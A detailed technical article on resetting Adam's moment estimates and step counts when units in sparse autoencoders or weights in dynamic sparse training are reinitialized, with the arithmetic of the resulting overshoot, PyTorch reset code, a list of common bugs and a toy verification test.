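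Copied values also need the right count. Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization*, start v above zero for a whole network at the beginning of training, when t is zero too. Their formula for the first step is:

```
|step| = α·|g| / √( g² + v_0·β2/(1 − β2) )
```

If v_0 equals g², the correct long-run value for a steady gradient, the first step is 0.032α. Bias correction is designed for a v that starts at zero, so here it initially makes v a thousand times too large. The error fades slowly. With a steady gradient, step k has size α·√(1 − β2^k), which reaches 0.31α at step 100 and 0.80α at step 1,000. Copying v into a reinitialized unit and restarting its count would cause the same long delay.

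Abduweili and Liu attribute their results to starting v near its eventual value. In a German–English translation model, ordinary Adam without a learning-rate warm-up had a higher training loss early on, and a nonzero v_0 removed the need for the warm-up. But by their equations, a v_0 of that size acts as a warm-up lasting thousands of steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the accurate v or the slow start was responsible.

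### Warming up the unit's learning rate

Giving a replaced unit its own step count has a weakness that a warm-up can address. As at the start of training, the first step has the full size α, and a single batch sets its direction. If the gradients are pure noise, this step is 4.4 times the usual size. *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (2019) argues more generally that Adam's scaling has a very large variance when it is based on few gradients, and proposes this as the reason warm-up helps whole networks.

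If a replaced unit has its own Adam step count, adding a ten-step warm-up reduces its first step to 0.1α. Over 12 steps, the total movement falls from 12α to 7.5α when the gradient is steady, and the distance moved falls from 4.2α to 2.3α when the gradient's sign is random. These are modest gains over using a separate step count alone.

A short warm-up is not a substitute for giving the new unit its own step count. With a shared count and no warm-up, the update grows until step 12, where it peaks at 6.57α. A warm-up that ends at step 10 shrinks the early updates but leaves this peak unchanged, so the total over the first 12 steps only falls from 68α to 46α. A longer warm-up lowers the peak to the size the update would have without warm-up at the step where the warm-up ends, which is 3.24α for 100 steps and 1.26α for 1,000. To bring the peak close to α, the warm-up would have to last about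 as long as v's averaging window, and the new unit would learn slowly throughout.

*Accelerated Training via Incrementally Growing Neural Networks using Variance Transfer* (2023) adapts the learning rate for each part of a growing network to that part's age. The researchers compared three settings: clearing Adam's averages at each growth phase, keeping them, and keeping them while also adapting the rate. The third did best. Because clearing reset the averages for old weights as well as new ones, the result is stronger evidence about preserving the state of trained weights than about the best starting state for new ones.

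### Keeping the old state of a dead unit

If the program doesn't reset Adam's state when it replaces a dead unit, the first steps depend on how much of v is left. The values in the table are for new gradients that are steady and as large as the old ones were.

| Steps without a gradient before replacement | Share of v remaining | First step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 93% | 0.10α | 1.04α |
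| 1,000 | 37% | 0.16α | 1.58α |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1.14α | 5.44α |
| 12,500 | 0.0004% | 3.16α | 6.57α |

The last row corresponds to the window that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders. So little of v is left after this window that keeping it is almost the same as zeroing it without resetting the shared step count t. A researcher who compares "no reset" with "reset m and v, leave t alone" after such a long window should therefore expect to find no difference.

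The first row corresponds to Gao and colleagues' window of 10 million tokens, assuming that no auxiliary loss gives the dead latent a gradient. Here the kept v works like a well-chosen copied v, and leaving Adam's state unchanged seems better in theory.

That assumes the gradients are equal before and after the replacement, which is doubtful. A nearly dead unit fires on few inputs, so its last gradients may have been much smaller than those of its replacement. A tenfold increase in gradient size has the same effect on the denominator as 4,600 more silent steps, because both reduce the old v a hundredfold relative to the new squared gradients. With such an increase, the 76-step case gives a first step of about α and a peak of 5.2α.

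### Keeping the old state of a dormant unit

In a dormant unit, both m and v may still be fresh. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived the step for a weight whose steady gradient suddenly changes by some factor, here called r, while Adam keeps everything:

```
step = α·( β1^k + r·(1 − β1^k) ) / √( β2^k + r²·(1 − β2^k) )
```

They were studying reinforcement learning, where the objective changes during training, but replacing a weight can change its gradient in the same way. For very large r, the formula approaches the one for zeroed averages with a shared count. Small or negative values of r show the effects of stale state more clearly.

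The first case is r = −1, where the new gradient is as large as the old one and points the other way. Here v is correct, so the error comes entirely from m. The weight moves in the wrong direction for six steps, covering 2.4α, and only returns to its starting point around step 14. From then on it stays 9α behind a weight whose m started at zero. This is the largest lag the old m can cause while v stays roughly constant, and it occurs only if the old gradients all had the same sign. For a weight that had been receiving mostly noise, a lag of 2α is more typical.

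When r = 0.1, the new gradient has the same sign as the old but is a tenth as large. The old m again pushes the weight for a few dozen steps. After that, the old v, which is a hundred times too large, holds the step to 0.11α at step 100 and 0.16α at step 1,000. The step reaches half its normal size after about 3,500 steps. If the small gradient also points the other way, the weight needs nearly 100 steps to undo the push from m. In a training run that replaces units every thousand steps, a new unit with such small gradients might not have enough time to learn before the next round.

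Adam can move a replaced unit's outgoing weights too much and its incoming weights too little. The gradient of the outgoing weights is proportional to the unit's activation, while the gradient of the incoming weights is not. Suppose the old unit's activation was 0.025 times the layer average, the dormancy threshold that Sokar and colleagues used, and the new unit's activation equals the average. Other things being equal, the outgoing gradients become forty times larger, and those weights move by about 6.4α at step 12, almost as if v had started from zero. The incoming weights may still have a large v from the old unit and barely move.

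*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* also tested a full reset of Adam alongside its exchange of v between whole networks. In one comparison, the exchange changed the difference between the networks' responses from +0.0324 to −0.0141, while the full reset brought it to within 0.01 of zero. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a full reset removes the old v's effect.

Another option is to restart the count without clearing m and v, as Ellis and colleagues do when the objective changes in reinforcement learning. This caps the step after a large increase in the gradient. If the gradient doesn't change, however, bias correction enlarges a v that was already the right size, and the step falls to 0.15α at step 12 before slowly recovering. The old m also still influences the direction of a replaced unit's updates, though less strongly.

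### When ε changes the answer

The calculations so far have ignored ε. This is riskier when v is zeroed but the step count is shared, because after one step √v is only 0.032 times the size of the gradient. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the first step falls to half its expected size when the gradient is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the replaced unit has its own step count, that happens only when the gradient is 10⁻⁸.

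For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, the shared count gives a smaller first step than the own count. Its first step is 0.76α instead of 3.16α, while the own count gives 0.91α. The shared count still overshoots later because √v grows and ε doesn't, but the step size peaks at 3.6α around step 20 instead of 6.57α. Gao and colleagues' smaller ε of 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ restores most of the early overshoot, with a first step of 2.6α. Changing ε for another reason can therefore also change how much harm a shared count does.

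Even when a program resets m, v and t correctly, the size of a new unit's first steps also depends on where the program adds ε. Kingma and Ba mention a faster order of computation that adds a constant to the uncorrected √v, and *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) notes that TensorFlow uses this order, with a default constant of 10⁻⁷. If the new unit has its own step count, ε then has a much larger effect on the first steps, because the uncorrected √v is still very small. For a gradient of 10⁻⁶, the first step is 0.24α with TensorFlow's form and default, and 0.99α with Kingma and Ba's main algorithm and an ε of 10⁻⁸.

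A kept or copied v of normal size usually keeps √v well above ε, so ε rarely matters for those treatments.

### How far the new weights travel

Whether any of this matters depends on the learning rate. Take a new weight vector of length 1 with 512 entries, such as a latent's encoder row for activations of that size. If every entry moves by the same distance, the length of the whole movement is √512, or about 22.6, times as large. Twelve steady steps add about 68α per entry with a shared count and 12α with an own count, which gives these lengths:

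| Gradients over the first 12 steps | Count | α = 0.001 | α = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Shared | 1.55 | 0.077 |
| Steady | Own | 0.27 | 0.014 |
| Random signs | Shared | 0.51 | 0.026 |
| Random signs | Own | 0.096 | 0.005 |

At Adam's default learning rate of 0.001, a steady gradient with a shared count moves the vector by one and a half times its length in 12 steps. If the movement is at right angles to the starting direction, the vector turns by 57 degrees, compared with 15 degrees when the unit has its own count. The larger turn largely removes the benefit of choosing the new direction carefully. If the movement also lowers z on every input, the unit can die again within a few steps of its replacement. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the same gradients turn the vector by about 4 degrees with a shared count and less than 1 degree when the unit has its own.

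The steady case is close to the worst case, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The unit gets a gradient in every batch. With small batches, a rarely firing latent doesn't.
- All 512 gradients keep their sign and size for 12 steps, even though the weights are moving. In practice, a vector that has moved by more than its own length would probably get different gradients.
- The replacement comes late in training, at the full learning rate. At a shared count of about 1,000 the peak is 5.2α, and if the learning rate has already decayed, every movement shrinks with it.
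- The gradients are large enough for ε to be negligible.
- Nothing rescales the vector in between. Training usually holds dictionary vectors at unit length, which removes any growth in length but not the change of direction.

A large movement isn't always harmful, since a steady gradient usually points somewhere useful and a fast start may get the unit there sooner. But the extra speed arises because v was reset to zero, regardless of how good the direction is. At every step, the shared step count multiplies signal and noise by the same factor. Someone who wants new units to learn faster can do so deliberately by giving them their own step count and a higher learning rate.

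## Carrying out the reset in code and verifying it

A new unit's first updates stay close to α in size if the program clears its m and v and restarts its step count. Clearing m and v takes a few lines of code in PyTorch, but restarting the count is harder because PyTorch doesn't keep a separate count for each unit.

### The order of operations

The best time to replace a unit is just after an optimizer step and before the next forward pass. If the program replaces it after computing the gradients but before applying them, a gradient computed for the old weights enters the new averages. A dead unit's gradient is zero, so this only affects dormant units. A program that sums gradients over several batches should wait to replace units until it has applied the sum.

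In the code below, `enc` holds the incoming weights and `dec` the outgoing ones. PyTorch stores a linear layer's weights with one row per output, so a hidden unit corresponds to a row of `enc.weight` but a column of `dec.weight`. PyTorch stores m and v as `exp_avg` and `exp_avg_sq`.

```
# just after opt.step(), with gradient tracking off
idx = units to replace
enc.weight[idx]    = new_rows
enc.bias[idx]      = new_biases
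dec.weight[:, idx] = new_columns

for name in ("exp_avg", "exp_avg_sq", "max_exp_avg_sq"):
    if name in opt.state[enc.weight]:
        opt.state[enc.weight][name][idx]    = 0
        opt.state[enc.bias][name][idx]      = 0
        opt.state[dec.weight][name][:, idx] = 0

age[idx] = 0        # steps since replacement, used below
```

The `max_exp_avg_sq` entry exists only under AMSGrad, a variant of Adam whose denominator uses the largest v so far instead of the current one. In a sparse autoencoder, all latents share the bias b_d, so its averages should not be reset.

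The new values have to go into the existing tensors. If the program creates a new weight tensor and attaches it to the layer, the optimizer keeps updating the old one, and the layer stops learning. When several GPUs each hold a copy of the network, every copy also needs the same `idx` and new values. If each GPU draws replacements from its own batch, the copies diverge.

### Restarting the count

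A 2024 version of PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adam* creates one number, `step`, for each weight tensor. Adam adds one to it at every update and computes both bias-correction divisors from the result. Setting `step` to zero therefore restarts the count for every unit in the tensor. The new unit gets the right step size, but the live units slow down for thousands of steps because Adam corrects averages that don't need it.

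One remedy is to replace `step` with a tensor that has an entry for each unit. The default code converts `step` to an ordinary number, so a longer tensor causes an error. With the option `capturable=True`, intended for recording sequences of GPU operations, `step` remains a tensor. PyTorch can then broadcast it across the weights, which gives each unit its own divisors. This remedy also requires `foreach=False`, which selects the plain loop instead of the batched version of Adam that PyTorch uses by default on NVIDIA GPUs.

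```
opt = Adam(params, capturable=True, foreach=False)

# once, after the first optimizer step (t = current count)
opt.state[enc.weight]["step"] = t * ones(n, 1)
opt.state[enc.bias]["step"]   = t * ones(n)
opt.state[dec.weight]["step"] = t * ones(1, n)

# at each replacement
opt.state[enc.weight]["step"][idx]    = 0
opt.state[enc.bias]["step"][idx]      = 0
opt.state[dec.weight]["step"][:, idx] = 0
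```

This relies on PyTorch's internal code, which could change in any release, so it's worth rerunning the test at the end of this section after an upgrade.

PyTorch adds one to the step count before it computes the divisors, so the count must restart at 0. Restarting it at 1 makes the first step 0.74α instead of α. *SMET*, a sparse-training method, resets the count of a regrown weight to 1, which is right only if the program doesn't add one before the first update. The Adam implementation in Cerebras's training library stores β1^t and β2^t instead of a count, again one of each per tensor. It starts them at β1 and β2, the values used on step 1.

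Some optimizers keep separate step counts by design. *Source code for musisep.dictsep.adam_b* implements a version of Adam for a dictionary whose columns each describe one musical instrument. It stores the step count `t` as an array with one entry per column and has a method for resetting a single instrument.

### Scaling the update instead

The other remedy leaves PyTorch's count alone and shrinks the new unit's updates. The required factor is the inverse of the overshoot worked out earlier:

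```
c_k = √(1 − β2^k) / (1 − β1^k)
```

At the default decay rates, c is 0.316 at step 1, 0.152 at step 12 and 0.309 at step 100. It amounts to a learning rate for one unit, but PyTorch sets learning rates for whole tensors. The program can let Adam take its normal step and then undo part of the change:

```
young = units with age < 5000
old   = copy of their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights
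opt.step()
age[young units that have had a nonzero gradient] += 1
for each young unit with age k > 0:
    weights = old + c_k * (weights − old)
```

PyTorch can run a function before or after every optimizer step, so this code doesn't have to go in the training loop. If training normally rescales dictionary vectors to unit length, they should be rescaled again after it runs.

The factor c_k applies when the shared count t is large enough that bias correction is negligible. When t is below about 5,000, the program should divide c_k by the same expression with t in place of k. A small error also remains because ε has more influence under a shared count. For a gradient of 10⁻⁶, the scaled first step is 0.76α instead of 0.99α. The step-tensor method doesn't have this error.

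With either method, the new unit's count should stay at zero until its first nonzero gradient. The code above does this through `age`. With a step tensor, the program can reset a new unit's entry to zero before each update while its v is still all zeros.

Checkpoints need to include `age`. If a run stops 12 steps after a replacement and resumes without that array, the correction disappears, and a unit with a steady gradient takes steps of about 6.5α instead of α.

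### What published code clears

AI Safety Foundation's *Adam Optimizer with a reset method* documents a version of Adam for training sparse autoencoders. Its `reset_neurons_state` function takes a weight tensor, a list of latents and an axis. The example calls it three times, with axis 0 for the encoder's weights and biases and axis 1 for the decoder's weights. According to the documentation, the reset is needed because Adam keeps two running averages. The documentation doesn't mention the step count or AMSGrad's stored maximum, although the class accepts the AMSGrad option, so it is worth testing how the reset handles both.

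The same class can handle several autoencoders, each trained on a different part of a model. The argument that selects an autoencoder defaults to the first, so omitting it when resampling the second clears the first one's averages instead.

The code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) includes a copy of *dictionary_learning*, another sparse autoencoder library, which Marks, Karvonen and Mueller published in 2024. In that copy, the standard trainer's `resample_neurons` function writes a new encoder row, a zero bias and a new dictionary vector for each dead latent. It then sets m and v to zero for exactly those weights and leaves `step` unchanged. If there are more dead latents than inputs in the batch, it replaces only one latent per input and leaves m and v unchanged for the rest.

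On its own, this reset would let the new latents overshoot. But when resampling is on, the library also drops the learning rate for the whole autoencoder to near zero and raises it again over 1,000 steps by default. A warm-up that long removes most of the overshoot, so not restarting the step count does little harm. However, the live latents lose about half of their possible movement over those 1,000 steps. Shortening the warm-up to a few steps would avoid that loss but bring the overshoot back.

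*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* describes a similar schedule, which cuts the learning rate to a tenth after resampling and then warms it up again. It reports better results for autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. It compared runs with no warm-up to runs with warm-up both at the start and after resampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on new latents.

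### Faults that can go unnoticed

The library code that Pach and colleagues copied looks up Adam's averages by position, with the encoder's weights at position 1, the encoder's biases at 2 and the decoder's weights at 3. That order is right for the standard autoencoder, but the top-k autoencoder in the same library creates its decoder first, which puts the decoder's weights at position 1. Copying the reset code into a top-k trainer would usually cause an error, because the code selects latents with a true-or-false mask whose length wouldn't fit. If the code used a list of latent numbers instead, it could clear the wrong averages without warning. Looking up the state by weight tensor, as in the code above, avoids this.

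A similar mistake is to clear a row of the decoder's optimizer state instead of a column. With 512 activations and 4,096 latents, the decoder has 512 rows, so most latent indices cause an error, but the first 512 don't. For one of those, the code clears the state for one entry in every latent's dictionary vector and leaves stale state for 511 of the new latent's 512 entries. Some programs store the decoder transposed, so clearing a row is correct there. Comments in the copied library call this "a major footgun".

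Under AMSGrad, a reset that doesn't clear the stored maximum of the second-moment estimate can slow a unit permanently, because the maximum never decays. If the old unit's gradients were ten times as large as the new unit's, the new unit's updates are a tenth of their normal size for as long as its gradients stay that size.

The remaining faults arise when a program keeps weights or optimizer state in more than one place or in a compressed form.

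In mixed-precision training, the network often runs on 16-bit weights while the optimizer updates a 32-bit copy. If the reset changes only the 16-bit weights, the next optimizer step overwrites them with the old weights from the 32-bit copy. A unit that revives for one step and then dies again is a sign of this problem. The reset should write to the 32-bit copy and refresh the 16-bit weights from it.

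Some programs keep a running average of the weights and use it for evaluation. With a decay rate of 0.999, the old weights still make up 37% of the average 1,000 steps after a reset, so the unit can appear active in the training network but dead in the evaluated one. Copying the new weights into the average at the reset prevents this.

To save memory, large training runs often shard the optimizer state across GPUs, and some systems first flatten several weight tensors into one long array. In that array, an encoder row is contiguous but may continue on another GPU, while a decoder column is scattered at regular intervals. Reset code written for ordinary matrices may fail, or it may clear the state of unrelated weights, which then take oversized steps. The code has to either convert the row and column indices to positions in the sharded array, or gather the full state, edit it and shard it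 again.

An 8-bit optimizer typically stores each running average as a short code and keeps one scale for each block of neighbouring numbers. Writing the code 0 may not store the value zero, because in formats based on a lookup table it can stand for the most negative value the block can represent. The reset should therefore decode the block, set the reinitialized unit's entries to zero and encode the block again.

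Even after a correct edit, rounding can affect a new unit more than its neighbours. After the first step, the unit's v is a thousandth of its eventual value. If v is stored with 255 evenly spaced levels and a neighbour in the block has a full-sized v, the new value rounds to zero. This repeats at every step, so v never builds up, and under a shared count the step size climbs towards 32α. Practical formats often space their levels more closely near zero, which reduces the problem. Decoder columns are more vulnerable to this than encoder rows, because the usual storage order puts other latents' weights next to each of their entries.

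Quantizing the optimizer's averages can also make updates too small. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire) reports this for autoencoders that learn an activation threshold for each latent. The thresholds moved by 1.041 times the learning rate per step with full-precision averages, but by only 0.0783 times with quantized ones. These figures come from a single short run without any replacements. Dividing the actual movement per step by the learning rate is also a good way to check a reset.

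### Adafactor and Muon

The procedure above depends on Adam storing a separate m and v for every weight. Adafactor saves memory by storing only row and column totals of the squared gradients. For the weight in row i and column j, it estimates v as:

```
v_ij ≈ R_i · C_j / Σ R
```

Adafactor keeps a running total R_i for each row and C_j for each column. In an encoder, the program can reset a unit's R_i, but the unit's past gradients also contributed to every C_j, and Adafactor doesn't record how much each unit contributed. With thousands of units with gradients of similar size, this leftover contribution is small. It matters more if the old unit had unusually large gradients or if the program replaces many units at once.

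Setting R_i to zero causes a bigger problem. Adafactor normally has no bias correction and averages over longer periods as training goes on. At step 10,000, a new squared gradient gets a weight of about 0.0006, so a new unit's first update would be about 40 times its normal size. Adafactor then limits the root mean square of the whole matrix's update. With 4,096 units, this would leave the new unit's update at about 34 times normal and shrink the other units' updates by about 15%. Setting R_i to the median for live units is safer.

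Muon stores a momentum for every weight and no second-moment estimate v, so clearing the unit's slice is easy. But Muon computes the update by orthogonalizing the whole momentum matrix, which makes its singular values roughly equal, so each unit's update depends on every other unit's momentum. Clearing one row therefore slightly changes the updates of live units too.

In an autoencoder with many more latents than activations, one latent has little influence on the orthogonalization, so its update is roughly proportional to its own momentum. With plain momentum and a decay rate of 0.95, a latent whose momentum has been cleared starts at about 5% of its steady update and approaches full size over tens of steps. Its step count doesn't need to be restarted. In a matrix with fewer units than inputs, orthogonalization can immediately scale a small momentum up to a nearly full-sized update.

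### A test on a toy layer

The following test for Adam needs no data, because it sets the gradients by hand. It uses 8 units, 5 inputs and 5 outputs, in double precision, with the default decay rates and a constant learning rate. Weight decay, gradient clipping and any rescaling of the weights should be off.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    set every gradient to +1
    opt.step()

replace unit 3, with all its new weights at zero

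for k = 1 to 100:
    set unit 3's gradients to −1 and all others to +1
    before = copy of all weights
    take one optimizer step, including any scaling by c_k
    change = (weights − before) / α
    if k is 1, 12 or 100:
        check that every weight of unit 3 changed by +1.00
        check that every other weight changed by −1.00
```

A tolerance of 0.01 is enough. Unit 3's gradient has to change sign at the replacement, because if it stayed at +1, a program that cleared nothing would also produce steps of exactly α and pass the test.

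When the test fails, the numbers usually identify the fault. These are the changes in unit 3's weights, in multiples of α:

| What the program did | Step 1 | Step 12 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared m and v, restarted the unit's count | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cleared m and v, kept the shared count | 3.16 | 6.57 | 3.24 |
| Cleared nothing | −0.80 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Cleared only m | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
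| Cleared only v | −25.3 | 3.98 | 3.24 |
| Restarted the count at 1 instead of 0 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Restarted the count but left AMSGrad's maximum | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Attached a new weight tensor to the layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clearing v but not m is the worst of these mistakes. Adam then divides the full-sized old momentum by the square root of a near-zero v, so the first step is 25α in the wrong direction. The limit of about 7.27α on Adam's steps doesn't apply, because no sequence of gradients could have produced that combination of m and v.

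Checking the other seven units is just as important. If the program restarts the step count for the whole tensor, unit 3 still passes, but its neighbours move by 0.32, 0.15 and 0.31 instead of 1.00. If it clears a row of the decoder instead of a column, one outgoing weight of each neighbour moves by 3.16, 6.57 and 3.24.

In a real run, only the first step after a replacement gives an exact value to check, because later steps depend on how noisy the gradients are. If ε is negligible, each new weight should move by α on its first nonzero gradient. If it moves by 3.16α, the step count is still shared.

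This check needs 32-bit weights. A typical entry in a vector of length 1 with 512 entries is about 0.044, and near that value, numbers in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 0.00024 apart. At a learning rate α of 0.00005, a correct first step of α is too small to change such a weight, while a faulty step of 3.16α is rounded up to 0.00024.

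## Regrown weights in sparse training

The clearest measurements of the harm from a shared step count come from sparse training, where a program replaces millions of individual weights at a time instead of a few units. A sparse network uses only some of its possible weights and holds the rest at zero, which can save memory and computation. Its density is the share of weights in use. Dynamic sparse training keeps the density fixed but changes which weights are in use. Every hundred steps or so, the program drops some active weights and regrows, or activates, the same number of inactive ones.

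Most methods drop the weights closest to zero. They differ in how they choose which weights to regrow, and that choice affects whether a regrown weight has any optimizer state to start from.

### How three methods choose

Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), which Mocanu and colleagues introduced in 2018, regrows weights at random, so it does not need to store information about absent weights. Yang (2025), in *The Lifecycle Principle*, notes that such methods typically start a new weight at zero or a small random value.

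Gradients can guide the choice of which weights to regrow, because even an absent weight has a gradient. For a weight that would connect input x_j to a working unit, the gradient is x_j·(d·δ), which doesn't include the weight's own value. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) describes RigL, a method that regrows the absent weights with the largest gradients in the current batch. RigL needs these gradients only when it changes the connections, and it can discard each layer's gradients after ranking them. It stores no momentum for absent weights. A regrown weight starts at zero, so it doesn't change the network's output until its first update.

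Gradients from a single batch give a noisy ranking of absent weights. *Sparse Networks from Scratch* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduces Sparse Momentum, which ranks them by a running average of their gradients, the same average that SGD with momentum uses for its updates. The method keeps this average for every weight, present or absent, and regrows weights after each pass through the training data. With a decay rate of 0.9, the average mostly reflects the last few dozen batches. Sparse Momentum also shifts weights between layers, giving more new weights to layers whose active weights have larger average momentum.

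| Method | Chooses by | Starting value | Starting optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SET | Chance | Usually zero or a small random number | None |
| RigL | Gradient size in the current batch | Zero | None |
| Sparse Momentum | Size of the average gradient | Zero | The average that led to its selection |

In Sparse Momentum, the inherited average isn't stale, because it comes from gradients the weight received while its value was zero, and the weight starts again from zero. The exception is a weight that the method drops and regrows in the same update. Its average comes from gradients it received while it was still nonzero, although its value was among the smallest in its layer.

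Dettmers and Zettlemoyer tested how much it matters to rank weights by momentum when choosing which to regrow. In a ResNet-50 image classifier with 10% of its weights, ranking gave a test error of 27.07% on ImageNet, and choosing weights at random raised it by 7.29 percentage points. In a smaller classifier trained on CIFAR10, random choice was slightly better. These experiments compared ways of choosing weights but did not test which optimizer state to give them. Testing the state would require choosing weights by momentum in every run, then setting that momentum to zero in half of the runs.

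The closest available evidence is a comparison by Evci and colleagues of RigL, whose regrown weights start without momentum, and Sparse Momentum, whose regrown weights start with it. Both were tested on the same kind of network, with a similar distribution of weights across layers. At 20% density, RigL reached 75.1% accuracy and Sparse Momentum 75.2%. At 10% density, they reached 73.0% and 72.9%. Starting without momentum did not visibly reduce accuracy, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

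These networks were trained using SGD with momentum, which explains why a missing history did little harm. In this method, each step is proportional to the running average of gradients. When a regrown weight's average starts at zero, its first step is one tenth of the steady size and its steps reach about 72% of that size by step 12, so the worst result is a slow start. Adam also divides by √v, and when v starts at zero under a shared step count, the same missing history makes the first steps too large.

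### Dense and sparse buffers

Research code often simulates sparsity by storing the full weight tensor and multiplying it by a mask of ones and zeros, so the optimizer's arrays also contain entries for absent weights. Whether those entries accumulate values depends on whether the program masks the gradients before the optimizer uses them, which is easy to overlook in someone else's code.

Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021) rebuilt RigL and its competitors in PyTorch for *Reproducibility Report Rigging the Lottery* and confirmed RigL's main results on two small image datasets. However, they found it tricky to verify that each competing method's gradient or momentum buffers were sparse or dense as its definition required. They write that the choice between sparse and dense buffers had "a substantial impact" on Sparse Momentum, but give no figures for the difference. The documentation of their code,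 *sparselearning package*, lists a `dense_gradients` switch that is off by default and a `reset_momentum` function that masks the momentum buffers.

Sparse Momentum is so sensitive to gradient masking because it uses momentum to rank the absent weights it might regrow. If the program masks the gradients, the averages of absent weights decay towards zero, and only those of the weights it has just dropped are still sizeable. The ranking would then mostly bring back those same weights, so the connections would hardly change. The code would still run without an error and give a plausible accuracy.

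If a program is meant to discard Adam's state for absent weights but mistakenly leaves their gradients unmasked, each absent weight builds up an m and a v that match its gradient, and it takes steps of normal size when it regrows. This hides the overshoot that discarding the state would cause, so regrown weights can overshoot in one implementation of "SET with Adam" and not in another.

Before each optimizer step, Cerebras's training library explicitly multiplies every state tensor that has the same shape as the weights by the mask. This keeps m and v at zero for absent weights but leaves a step count unchanged, because its shape is different. With Adam, a regrown weight therefore starts with both averages at zero and a shared step count, the combination that produces the overshoot. The library's version of RigL saves a copy of the full gradients before masking them, uses the copy to rank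 absent weights and then clears it, so the gradient that gets a weight selected never enters its m or v.

### Loss spikes after regrowth

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of this overshoot in language models. They trained LLaMA-type models with up to a billion parameters on web text, using Adam with the default decay rates. In their standard setup, they replaced 20% of the active weights every 100 steps. With both SET and RigL, the training loss jumped after each replacement and then gradually recovered. Dense training showed no such jumps.

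In a model with 240 million parameters, dropping weights without regrowing any eliminated the spikes, so losing the old weights did not cause them. In the same model, regrowing weights but preserving their Adam state substantially reduced or eliminated the spikes. Regrown weights therefore cause spikes mainly when they lack optimizer history. Xiao and colleagues also plotted update sizes and found that regrown weights received much larger updates than the others.

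Their explanation uses a standard inequality for a smooth loss. If Δθ is the change in the weights and L measures how sharply the loss can curve, then:

```
change in loss ≤ (gradient)·Δθ + (L/2)·‖Δθ‖²
```

The first term can lower the loss in proportion to the length of the update, while the second can raise it in proportion to the square of that length. Under a shared count, the first step is 3.16 times as long, which multiplies the second term by ten.

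Having many new weights makes this worse. Suppose the trained weights mostly receive noise, so that each moves by about 0.23α per step, and one fifth of the active weights are new. The table below compares the squared length of the first update after a replacement with that of an ordinary update.

| Treatment of the regrown weights | Squared length, relative to an ordinary update |
|---|---|
| Zero m and v, shared count | 39 |
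| Zero m and v, own count | 4.6 |
| Zero m and v, own count, 10-step warm-up | 0.84 |

Giving each new weight its own count removes most of the excess, but an update with 4.6 times the usual squared length could still disturb the network. Adding a short warm-up is therefore more useful here than it would be for a handful of new units.

The demonstration's two tests cover steps 200 to 400, early in training, with a replacement at step 300. Bias correction hasn't faded by then, so the overshoot is smaller than it would be late in training. A regrown weight's first step is about 1.6α instead of 3.16α, and the peak for a steady gradient is about 3.4α instead of 6.57α. The learning rate was also still rising, since the models warmed up over the first 10% of training. Spikes at that stage suggest that the overshoot can do harm even below its late-training size.

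The spikes were sharper when the program replaced a larger share of weights at once, and higher in larger models. They were also sharper with longer intervals between replacements. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to larger bursts of regrowth, but a longer interval doesn't put more weights into each burst if the share per replacement stays at 20%. Short intervals may instead leave the loss too little time to recover, so each new spike starts from a higher level and stands out less.

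At the default interval of 100 steps, regrown weights are still overshooting when the next replacement happens. Late in training, a weight with a steady gradient will have moved about 470α by then, compared with 100α if it had its own step count.

### What "preserved" state probably means

The test with preserved state is the strongest evidence that the optimizer is responsible, but Xiao and colleagues don't define what they preserved. An absent weight in a truly sparse network has no gradient history. They may have kept the m and v each weight had when it was last active, or they may have continued computing gradients for absent weights and updating their m and v, as a program with unmasked gradients would.

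The second reading fits the numbers better. The model's density was 25%, so with the default settings each replacement dropped 5% of all weights. At the step 300 regrowth, 80% of all weights were absent, including at most 15% that had previously been active. Random regrowth would have drawn fewer than one in five new weights from that previously active group. The others would have had no old state to restore, so most of the spike should have remained.

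If that reasoning is right, the test compared weights that started with no history against weights whose m and v already matched their current gradients. The matched averages are the best possible starting state, but they require the memory and computation that sparse training is meant to save. The test did not cover weights that return with averages from thousands of steps earlier.

### Own counts, warm-up and a higher learning rate

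The remedy from Xiao and colleagues, Sparse Memory-Efficient Training (SMET), stores m and v only for active weights, so a regrown weight has to start from zero. SMET restarts the step count for that weight and raises its learning rate linearly to the full value over ten steps. It also uses a higher learning rate throughout the sparse layers:

```
α_s = α_0 / √density
```

Here α_0 is the rate for the dense model. The scaling doubles the rate at a density of 25% and multiplies it by 3.16 at 10%. The idea is that a unit with fewer incoming weights needs larger changes in each of them, and the higher rate also makes up for the small early updates to regrown weights.

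The next table shows perplexity on held-out text for a model with 350 million parameters after 20,000 steps. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. In static training, the connections never change.

| Method | Density 0.5 | Density 0.3 | Density 0.2 | Density 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| SET | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
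| SET with own counts and warm-up | 22.52 | 24.08 | 25.59 | 27.67 |
| SET with higher learning rate | 24.79 | 25.05 | 26.53 | 28.20 |
| SMET (random choice, all changes) | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 27.83 | 28.85 | 29.90 |
| RigL's choice of weights, SMET's other changes | 22.52 | 24.01 | 24.78 | 26.50 |

At every density, SET and RigL did worse than static training, which leaves the connections unchanged, while SMET did better. The same pattern appeared in a Qwen-type model with 600 million parameters, trained on a different text dataset. The results have no error bars, but most of these gaps are large.

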